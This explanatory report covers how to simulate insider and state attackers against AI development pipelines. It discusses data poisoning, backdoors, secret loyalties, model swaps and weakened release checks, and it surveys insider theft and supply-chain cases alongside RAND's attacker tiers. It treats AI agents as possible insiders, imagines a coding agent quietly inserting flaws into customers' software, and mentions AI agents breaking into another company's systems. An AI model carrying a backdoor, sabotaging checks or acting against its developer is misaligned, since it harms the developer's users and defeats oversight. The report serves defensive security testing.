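# Simulating Insider Threats and Advanced Attackers Against AI Development Pipelines

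## AI development pipelines, their attackers and what it means to simulate an attack

An AI development pipeline consists of the people, data, code, computers and decisions that take an AI model from data collection through training and testing to release. Foreign intelligence services, criminals and competitors may want to steal a model or the know-how behind it. An employee may want to take that know-how to their next job, and some attackers would rather corrupt a model than steal it. The AI agents that now work inside AI companies can also do damage. Developers and outside researchers test the defences by imitating these attackers under controlled conditions and recording what happens. Security teams have long worked this way, but AI developers have unusual assets to protect, so a simulation has to start by identifying those assets and where they are.

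### From data to a running model

The first stage is data collection, in which developers gather text, code and images from the public internet and private suppliers, then clean and filter them. An attacker at this stage wants to slip in poisoned examples, which teach the model something its developer did not intend, and does not need a job at the company to do it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret modification of AI systems, calls this a "spray and pray" operation, in which an outsider publishes the material and hopes that a developer will collect it and that it will survive the filters and have the desired effect. The filter's rules are therefore worth stealing, since an attacker who had them would know what gets through. A small amount of poisoned data may be enough. The report cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 documents to plant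 a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

During training, a large cluster of chips processes the data for weeks or months and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so checkpoints are an obvious target. Another is the training recipe, which consists of the network's design, the choice and mixture of data, and the settings that keep a long run stable. An attacker who wants neither might still want to make the run fail.

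Post-training turns the raw model into a usable assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Most of this data is private, so poisoning it generally requires inside access, although outsiders can get in through ratings from ordinary users. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less strictly than data from the internet. If so, an insider at this stage is much more likely to succeed than an outsider who plants poisoned data on the public web.

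During evaluation, the developer measures what the model can do and whether it does anything dangerous. An attacker might want to obtain the private test questions or change the scores, because the developer uses the scores to decide whether to release the model. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in machine-learning pipelines, describes a check before production that combines automated performance tests with manual review. This description draws on general industry practice, and the largest AI developers add their own safety reviews.

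An attacker who wants to release a tampered model to the public has to get past that approval step by falsifying results, pressuring a reviewer, or replacing the approved file afterward. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about replacement, which they call a model swap. They propose signing each checkpoint cryptographically so that a substitution can be detected.

Serving a model puts copies of its weights on the machines that answer users' requests. More copies, and more staff with access, give a thief more opportunities. These machines also handle customers' data and contain the methods for running a large model cheaply, which a competitor would like to have.

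In an introduction to its AI red team (the authorised group that plays the attacker), NVIDIA warns that a compromise of one part of a pipeline probably affects the stages before and after it. Poisoned data ends up in the weights, and false test scores lead researchers to choose the wrong settings for the next run. NVIDIA suggests separate access rights for each stage, so that one incident does not spread through the whole pipeline.

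### Theft, tampering and sabotage

Theft copies something from the pipeline and leaves the original in place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they embody its spending on data, algorithms and computing. Know-how is harder to define. The sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months.

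A thief can use stolen weights immediately on their own machines, with no further research. A stolen insight yields no model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give RLHF as an example. An adversary who had learned of it before publication would have gained a lasting advantage, though no model to deploy. Weights make up a very large file, whereas someone can pass on some of the most valuable insights in a few sentences of conversation. An exercise that looks only for large network transfers therefore tests the protection of weights but shows almost nothing about how well a company protects its insights.

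Tampering changes data, code or the model so that the finished product serves the attacker. The result may be a backdoor or a general slant in the model's answers. Evaluators can find a slant fairly easily by asking many questions on the same subject. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests across many kinds of situations without needing a trigger.

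In a sabotage attack, the attacker disrupts the pipeline's work by slowing a training run, wasting it, or weakening a release check so that it passes models it should stop. Crude damage to weights tends to show quickly, because the model's error jumps and engineers can compare the model with earlier checkpoints. A weakened release check is harder to notice because it leaves a record with no sign of a problem. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" differently, to mean poisoning that makes a model less capable. They exclude bugs planted in training infrastructure from their scope, though they judge them "quite plausible" in an arms race.

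### Insiders, states and the ground between them

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and former employees. The threat is that an insider will use that access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly".

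CISA sorts insiders partly by intent and partly by employer, but for a simulation it matters more who is directing the harmful act. There are four possibilities. A malicious insider acts on their own account, out of greed, grievance or conviction. A coerced or recruited insider acts for someone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribes and threats among the means of recruitment, as well as a slower method in which the recruiter talks the target into a small breach and later threatens to report it. An unwitting insider means no harm but might click on a phishing link, or explain a training method to a friendly stranger at a conference, not knowing that the stranger's job is to collect such information. The fourth type is an employee whose account someone else has taken over.

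AI agents are the newest possible insiders, and the official definitions do not fit them well. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum on AI in the US government, reduces insider risk to two elements, authorised access and harmful action, and argues that AI models now meet both. It notes that most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. The new material covers AI that people use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-security company SailPoint, counted AI agents themselves as insiders.

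Apollo Research describes the risk from AI models as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from humans, which seems too strong, at least for anyone designing a test. A company can run the same agent through the same temptation a thousand times before giving it any access, which it cannot do with a new employee. But Apollo Research concedes that misbehaviour in a contrived test may not carry over to real use.

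The outside attacker that security planners fear most is the advanced persistent threat (APT). *Advanced Persistent Threats*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several attack vectors, including cyber, physical and deceptive methods. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts as defenders resist. It may aim to steal information, undermine a programme, or secure a position from which it could do either later.

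That definition allows an APT to work through insiders. A state can recruit an employee, or it can train its own agent to be an excellent job candidate and get hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the second method candidate placement, and rate it costly but highly effective. Banerjee and Aarne's table of attackers lists insider recruitment among a state's means of access and foreign recruitment among an insider's motives. RAND's five-tier ranking of attackers places a lone insider in the middle and leading states at the top, but states can use insiders too. Real campaigns chain several vectors, and an employee's login may be only one of them.

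### Filling in a threat-actor profile

A threat-actor profile describes an attacker by goal, resources, skill, starting access and usual methods, in enough detail to test against. Banerjee and Aarne add the consequences of getting caught, which limit what the attacker will try. Here are two invented examples.

| Part of the profile | Research engineer about to leave | State intelligence group |
|---|---|---|
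| Goal | Take a post-training method to a new employer | Copy the weights of the next model and keep a way back in |
| Resources | Spare time over a few weeks, no budget | Dozens of specialists, millions of dollars, a year or more |
| Skill | Expert in training models, ordinary in computer security | Expert in intrusion and recruitment, some knowledge of AI |
| Starting access | A valid account, the team's code and documents, colleagues' trust | None, beyond public information about staff and suppliers |
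| Usual methods | Copies what the job already allows, asks colleagues for the rest | Stolen credentials, a compromised supplier, an approach to an employee |
| Restraint | Prosecution, a ruined career | Diplomatic costs, reluctance to use up rare tools |

The attacker's starting access determines where an exercise begins. A test based on the engineer should give the red team a working account on the first morning, since the test isn't about the strength of the login page. In a test based on the state group, the red team starts outside and may spend the first few weeks finding a way in. The attacker's goal determines when the exercise ends. The engineer has succeeded once the method is written down somewhere outside the company, while the state group needs the whole file.

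If the group recruits the engineer, the new attacker profile combines the engineer's access and colleagues with the group's money, patience and technical help. Neither of the original tests would have covered this combination.

### Two catalogues of attacker behaviour

Testers rarely fill in the row on usual methods from scratch. MITRE, a US organisation that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATT&CK, which it describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques grounded in real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is an aim, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as guessing passwords. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the section for company networks in the October 2026 version lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 178 attacker groups.

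ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, covers attacks on AI systems. MITRE intends the two to be used together, which makes sense because someone stealing model weights may spend most of the operation on ordinary computers. ATLAS had 16 tactics and 101 techniques in August 2026, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*. *Towards Secure MLOps* sorts such techniques by the phase of the pipeline they threaten, which earlier surveys of attacks on machine learning mostly did not do.

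MITRE draws on red-team demonstrations and academic research as well as real attacks, so an entry in ATLAS does not show that a criminal or a spy has ever used the technique. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a helpful new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. But neither catalogue gives the probability that a given attacker will appear. Both also mostly cover what attackers do to computers, whereas the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence work, the cultivation of people, as their top concern about insights.

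### Ways of imitating an attack

A penetration test is the narrowest common exercise. Testers examine an agreed system, say the server that stores checkpoints, and report the weaknesses they find within a fixed time. In a red-team exercise the testers receive a goal instead, such as reaching the weights, and may take any route the rules allow. The defenders, or blue team, often do not know that it is happening, so the exercise also tests whether they notice. (In the AI industry "red teaming" frequently means something else, namely coaxing a finished model into harmful answers. NVIDIA's team does both kinds of work.)

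In adversary emulation, the red team uses only the known methods of one particular attacker. This makes it a more specific test than an open red-team exercise, and its results can be no better than the attacker profile. MITRE's CALDERA platform automates part of this work by running adversary profiles, and MITRE (2023) announced a plug-in, built with Microsoft, that added attacks on machine-learning systems, though at first with few profiles. Three years later, Cunningham and Dotter reported playbooks for emulating threats to AI systems. The initial scenarios included prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in a model's input) against company chatbots, which are quite different targets from a training cluster.

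In a tabletop exercise, the people who would have to respond to an attack talk through a scenario without anyone carrying it out. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a company has left a storage folder with production models open to the public, and somebody has changed the files. The participants discuss who is responsible for those models and whether those people would know about the change. The discussion can reveal that nobody is responsible, but it cannot establish that an alarm would have gone off.

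Finally, researchers can place an attacker in a simulated environment, either an artificial network or an artificial company with invented staff and ordinary daily traffic. They can repeat the attack as often as they like and try things that no company would permit on its live systems. But the simulation loses realism because the invented staff have only the habits that the researchers thought to give them.

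### What it means to validate resilience

All these exercises test a company's resilience: whether its defences prevent an attack and, if they don't, whether the company notices the attack, stops it in time and can recover. A single pass or fail verdict hides which of these succeeded. If a red team gets into the training cluster but the blue team cuts it off within the hour, before any weights have left, prevention has failed but the company has still done rather well.

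How soon a company must detect an attack depends on the harm. It must detect theft before the weights or the idea leave the company, because afterwards it cannot recall a copy or make a competitor forget a method. It has longer to detect tampering, in principle until release. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that misses this deadline and discovers after nine months that its coding agent has been inserting flaws into customers' software, which makes everything the agent wrote in that period suspect. Even when a company catches tampering before release, it has to establish when the change happened and retrain from a checkpoint that predates it, so an exercise that ends when the attack is detected doesn't test recovery.

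## Case records: theft, sabotage and supply-chain attacks at AI developers

Testers deciding which attackers to imitate can start with past attacks. The short public record consists of a few court cases against employees, an intrusion into OpenAI's internal discussions, and a series of tampered software packages that AI developers use. An important measure is dwell time, the period between an attacker's first harmful act and the victim's discovery of it. The attackers in this section are all people, although OpenAI's AI agents also broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

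### Two engineers accused of taking files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that lets chips in its data centres train large models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips and the systems that coordinate them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied more than 500 such files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The trial evidence came to over two thousand pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

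Ding wanted to use the material in business. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company to build software for training large models. He later sent the company's chat group a document about Google's computing platform with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google missed all of this at the time. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after that interview. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented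 himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Its investigators searched his network history and found a year of uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. The FBI made its first search on 6 January, the day before his flight.

The indictment describes fairly good defences at Google, which logged certain data transfers, required two-factor authentication and limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them. Ding was one of those staff. His uploads left traces in Google's records, but nobody connected them for 19 months. Other records placed him at his American office on days when he was in China. Google would have done well in an exercise that checked only whether it kept logs.

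The outcome of Ding's case has changed since the verdict, and so has the profile a tester should draw from it. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

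On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A tester who wrote the profile in January from the prosecutors' press release would probably have listed Ding as state-backed, which is no longer safe to assume after the August ruling.

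Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first engineers and helped to develop and train its Grok model. According to xAI's complaint against him, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li copied trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July 2025, the day he finished selling about $7 million of company shares, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs. It alleges that on the same day Li changed the password to an account that held some of the files, and that he later confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note.

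Seventeen days is a short dwell time. The files had already left by then, but xAI may have discovered the theft early enough to prevent their use. Li was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the dispute, a court issued a restraining order on 2 September that kept him from working there until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. A company that discovers a theft late can sometimes still limit the damage, at least when the thief is within reach of a court and hasn't yet passed the material on.

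The FBI searched Li's home and devices the day before xAI sued him. In February 2026, Beck Reed Riden lawyer Sarah Tishler said the FBI was still trying to prove that Li had stolen trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit. xAI also sued OpenAI over Li and a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who allegedly copied source code to a personal device before changing employers. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted the code before he joined. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to amend it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. Her rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and don't settle whether Li took anything.

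### An intern accused of sabotage

The best-known sabotage case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which accuses a doctoral intern of tampering with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024. According to TechNode (2024), the company says he did it because he was dissatisfied with how it had allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. He has repeatedly denied involvement.

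The dwell time was therefore at most three months, and possibly a few days. ByteDance has not explained how it caught the tampering. A tester would most like to know whether an alarm went off or a colleague wondered why the training runs kept failing.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. Social media posts in October 2024 described a disruption involving more than 8,000 chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars, but ByteDance called those figures exaggerated, according to the South China Morning Post. The company confirmed the dismissal only after the posts had spread, Fortune (2024) reported. In November it sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Lawyers cited by TechNode thought the sum was consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing. If the sum roughly matches the losses, an intern with ordinary access to a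 shared project could waste a million dollars of work without stealing anything. No judgment appears to have been reported.

### Attackers from outside

In early 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and controls on the model weights would not have protected the forum. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has not published how long the intruder had access.

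Other outsiders reached AI developers through their suppliers. Developers build their systems from free software packages that other people maintain, so an attacker who tampers with a popular package gets onto the machines of many organisations at once, but cannot choose which ones. From 25 to 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training neural networks, could also receive a malicious package that had the same name as one of PyTorch's own components and collected files and access keys. The PyTorch team then removed the package and warned users. The stable version was unaffected. Someone who claimed responsibility described the attack as security research.

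In December 2024, attackers compromised the automated process that Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, uses to publish new versions. They used it to release a version that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Ultralytics withdrew that version after about twelve hours, but it published the replacement through the same compromised process, and the replacement contained the same malware.

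More recent attackers have mostly wanted credentials. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, used AI coding assistants on developers' machines to search for secrets. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to different AI models. A programmer traced a crash on their computer to the package, and the public package index withdrew it within hours. Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers, confirmed it was among the companies affected.

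A week later attackers tampered with Axios, a package for web requests, and Google's threat analysts attributed the attack to a group linked to the North Korean state. OpenAI disclosed that a process for signing its Mac applications had run the malicious version. It found no evidence of misuse and replaced the signing certificate. The group mainly pursues money and the package has millions of users, so OpenAI was probably not its particular target. In October 2024 OpenAI had reported a more deliberate attempt, in which a group it suspected of being based in China sent malicious emails to its employees. OpenAI's defences blocked them.

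| Attacker | Access at the start | Asset | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google engineer (convicted of theft, appealing) | Authorised | Designs of chips and training systems | 19 months |
| Li, xAI engineer (alleged) | Authorised | Source code and other Grok material | 17 days |
| ByteDance intern (alleged, denied) | Authorised | Work and computing time of a training project | Three months at most |
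| Intruder at OpenAI, 2023 | None | Staff discussions of technology | Not public |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | None, used a public package index | Files and keys on developers' machines | Five days |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | None, broke into the publishing process | Users' computing power | About twelve hours for the first version |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stolen publishing credentials | Passwords and keys | Hours |
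| Axios, 2026 | A maintainer's hijacked account | Control of developers' machines | Hours |

The package attacks have much shorter dwell times than the insider cases, probably because more people can detect them. Thousands of strangers install the same package, and one of them will notice an overheated processor or a crash, whereas only Google could see what Ding was doing. But the package figures understate how long victims were exposed, because they measure only how long the malicious version stayed available. A key stolen in the first minute works until its owner replaces it, which might take weeks, and few companies publish how long they took to replace stolen keys.

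### From cases to a profile

Ding's case and the allegations against Li are similar enough to fit one profile, an engineer who copies a developer's know-how before leaving. The intern and the outsiders belong in other profiles because the intern allegedly aimed to cause disruption and the outsiders started without access.

Starting access is the first field to fill in because it has the best evidence. Both engineers had valid accounts and needed sensitive material for their work. The goal is nearly as clear. Ding planned to build a competing platform, and xAI alleges that Li meant to take its secrets to OpenAI. For resources, neither record describes a budget or a sponsor.

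Both men were experts in AI systems, but their cases don't show how skilled they were as intruders, because neither had to break into anything. The judge thought Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Testers should be wary of making a simulated insider more skilled than Ding, since even a feeble theft went unnoticed for 19 months.

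Ding copied files over almost a year, while Li allegedly did it in a day, so the profile needs a slow version and a fast one rather than an average of the two. A detector tuned to sudden large transfers might catch copying like Li's but miss copying like Ding's.

Ding's behaviour in December 2023 shows what an attacker can do after a first warning, which standard profiles leave out. He offered an innocent explanation, signed what the investigator asked him to sign and went ahead with his plan. If xAI is right, Li confessed but held something back. An exercise based on these cases should continue past the first alert to test whether investigators look beyond the files they already know about.

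| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Valid account, with code and designs needed for the job | Evidence from both cases |
| Goal | Reuse at a start-up or a rival | Evidence for Ding, allegation for Li |
| Resources | Own time, no sponsor | Evidence for Ding, little known about Li |
| Skill | Expert in AI systems, ordinary as an intruder | First half evidence, second half a guess |
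| Pace | A year of uploads, or a single day | One case for each version |
| Reaction to a warning | Cooperates in part, conceals the rest | Evidence for Ding, allegation for Li |
| Interest in weights | Would take them if the account allowed it | Guess |
| Restraint | Fear of prosecution and of a ruined career | Guess |

The entry on weights is the guess that matters most. The four categories of trade secret in the 2024 indictment cover chips, software and system designs. Beck Reed Riden's summary of xAI's amended complaint lists source code, training methods and data-centre plans. Neither list includes the weights of a trained model. The engineers may have had no access to weights or no use for them, and the two explanations call for different tests. Ding's theft counts carried up to ten years each, but he received less than one year in total, and it is unknown how that will affect other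 engineers' willingness to steal.

### What the record leaves out

The table includes only attacks that were discovered, which biases it towards careless attackers. Ding's earlier uploads were discovered after he had pitched his company at an investor conference. If he had not gone, Google might have accepted his explanation of the December files and never looked further back. The dwell times are also biased towards shorter ones, because an attack that is still unnoticed has no dwell time yet, and the longest ones are the most likely to be missing.

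A victim also can't count on learning of a theft from a rival's products. A company that loses a customer list finds out when a competitor starts calling its customers, but Beck Reed Riden points out that it is very hard to tell from outside whether a stolen file or method has shaped a large AI model. Ten weeks after an executive left the self-driving company WeRide, his new firm showed driving abilities that an expert thought impossible to develop in that time, and a court accepted this as evidence of copying. A suspicious leap would be hard to spot among AI developers because they release improved models so often.

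Companies also keep cases they discover to themselves. The public learned of the OpenAI intrusion more than a year after the staff did, and of the ByteDance dismissal about two months after it happened. Lawsuits further skew the record towards attackers whom a company can name and sue.

A successful state operation is the least likely kind of case to appear in the table. An employee recruited by an intelligence service can stay in the job without founding a company or addressing investors, and so leave none of the clues that exposed Ding. If the service only wants to read files, there is no damage to notice either. We would expect the table to contain no such case whether none had happened or several had succeeded, so the absence should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common they are. RAND's catalogue of attack vectors therefore relies on expert judgement as well as incidents.

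None of the three insiders in the table is known to have taken weights. Suppose, generously, that they were a random sample of all insiders who attack AI developers, and let p be the share of all such insiders who take weights. The chance of finding none among three is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 63 per cent. The cases are therefore compatible with most such insiders going after weights. They cannot support a claim such as "insiders usually want code", still less a yearly probability of attack.

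### Known cases as a minimum

The usual reply is that developers can design a test without knowing how often each attack happens. One documented case, even an unrepresentative one, proves that an attack is possible, and a developer that would miss that attack has a known weakness. On this view, a developer should at least be able to notice an engineer who copies designs for a year, a departing engineer who copies code in a day, a colleague who tampers with training jobs, and a trusted package that becomes malicious overnight.

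That argument is sound, but companies close the gaps that past attackers used, so a test built on old cases may only check whether those fixes work. This is a reason to keep adding cases and varying them, and to draw only modest conclusions from a pass. A developer that catches an imitation of Ding has shown little about its chances against a patient intelligence service.

The floor also depends on how much of a case the tester copies. Google caught the December 2023 upload within six days, so it would have passed an exercise modelled on that upload alone, but it would have failed one modelled on the same engineer's uploads from the year before.

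## Expert judgement: ranking attackers by resources and access

Well-funded attackers rarely appear in public cases, so for *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed people with first-hand knowledge of them. Many national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, so the reliability of RAND's numbers depends heavily on how it derived them from such opinions.

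### Five tiers of attack

RAND ranks attacks in five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind each attack and by what the attacker already has. The 2026 report on algorithmic insights keeps the 2024 tiers unchanged.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Already has | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
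| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies |
| OC3, insiders | Usually one, with less expertise | Not specified | Far less than the outsiders | Significant access | A disgruntled employee, a senior researcher |
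| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access developed over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

A tier describes a single operation. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A tester who writes "a leading state" in a threat-actor profile still has to decide how badly that state wants this particular model before choosing a tier.

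The budgets for the top tiers look small. At OC4, $10 million split among 100 specialists is $100,000 each for a year's work, which would barely cover salaries. The figure makes more sense if the state has already paid for most of what it uses. RAND warns against pricing a state's attack by the market cost of its tools, such as $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser, because a state that already owns the tool can reuse it for very little. So a company can't imitate an OC4 attacker just by giving its red team $10 million, because the team would still lack the state's stock of secret software flaws, its legal cover and its access to other people's communications.

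### From tiers to attack vectors and defences

A developer that wants to withstand attackers in a given tier needs to know what they can do. RAND (2024) listed 38 attack vectors, which are single techniques that could help someone steal model weights. RAND included a technique if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

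Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors for algorithmic insights. They describe these as 38 vectors from the 2024 report and six new ones, most of which are ways to learn an idea without copying a file, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing an employee out in conversation. But their 2026 list also omits password guessing, which is on the 2024 list, and includes seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, which are neither on the 2024 list nor among the six. The rise from 38 to 44 is therefore a poor measure of how much harder insights are to protect.

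For each vector and tier, RAND's 2024 experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. Five of the vectors show how much the pattern varies:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that the company has failed to update | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Level 1 |
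| Tampering with outside code that the developer builds on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Level 2 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Level 3 |
| Getting a trained agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Level 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Level 5 |

The last column comes from the rule that connects the scores to RAND's five security levels. A company at level 1 can probably stop OC1 operations, a company at level 2 can probably stop most OC2 operations, and so on. For level 5, RAND says only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most OC5 operations. A defence against a vector belongs at the lowest level whose matching tier scores above 1. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so defences against it start at level 3. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, for example to add backup defences, so the final level of some measures may differ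 from the one in the column.

The report on insights shows most clearly what each level requires of a company. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that teams share sensitive research only with those who need it and that departing staff go through a proper exit procedure. Level 3 adds monitoring of staff behaviour and a ban on personal devices for AI research. Level 4 adds strict travel rules, compulsory holidays (during which a stand-in may notice something odd) and cryptographic barriers between projects, so that even a planted employee can reach only one area of research. At level 5, some insights are open only to people with a security clearance or its equivalent, and the company provides living quarters on site. A company can aim for different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

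For most vectors, RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with only level 1 defences, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against a developer with better security. The experts also counted any step that brought the attacker closer to the weights as a success, even if the attacker never reached them.

The scores reflect an attacker's willingness to act as well as its ability. A state could certainly find people to carry out an armed break-in, but the technique scores only 2 at OC4, presumably because a state would hesitate to order one. An authorised red team does not face prison or a diplomatic crisis, so it may succeed at a technique much more often than the score suggests, even if the experts were right.

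Each technique's score already allows for whether the attacker can carry out the steps that have to come first. Multiplying the scores of several techniques to estimate the chance of a whole operation would therefore count some of the difficulties twice.

A score of 1 does not mean that a company can ignore the vector. If ten groups try independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. RAND makes the same point in general terms, but its rule for assigning defences is based on one operation at a time.

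### How RAND obtained the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security, but only two specialists in insider threats. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. After a first round of estimates, the researchers showed the experts draft scores and asked for corrections, then brought some of the experts together in workshops. The researchers rejected scores that contradicted documented cases. They describe the final scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because they could not average the ranges and comments that some experts gave.

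The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking and the three lower tiers. They disagreed much more about recruiting employees, physical intrusion and attacks through suppliers, and about the two highest tiers, OC4 and OC5. The scores are therefore least certain for a state that recruits an employee, a kind of attack that is also missing from the public record.

For the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Participants received worksheets for rating the vectors and defences two weeks before the workshop, and the researchers later interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence could counter it. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. To find security levels that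 were too weak or too strong, they calculated "gap scores", which compare the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences.

The 2026 report used yes-or-no answers, so its scores measure how many experts think an attack is feasible, whereas the 2024 scores measure how likely they think it is to succeed. Suppose all 20 experts think an attack has a 55 per cent chance of working. On the 2024 scale it would score 3. If they all also regard 55 per cent as feasible, they would all answer yes in 2026, and any straightforward conversion would give the attack the top score. A tester therefore shouldn't put scores from the two reports in the same table.

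The main finding of 2026 was that participants rated human-intelligence threats, and weaknesses in a company's own staffing and procedures, as highly feasible at every tier from OC1 to OC5. In 2024, by contrast, bribery, extortion and candidate placement all scored 1 at both OC1 and OC2.

The difference in assets explains part of the contrast. A hobbyist with $1,000 is unlikely to persuade an employee to hand over the weights, but might well learn something useful by chatting to a researcher at a conference. The details of the finding are also less dramatic than the summary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' examples of vectors open to every tier are exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and tampered software. Of these, they list only former employees under human intelligence. They attribute the success of such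 attacks mainly to human and procedural failures by the defender. The finding therefore supports testing for careless staff and loose procedures at every tier, but it is not evidence that an amateur could train an agent and get them hired.

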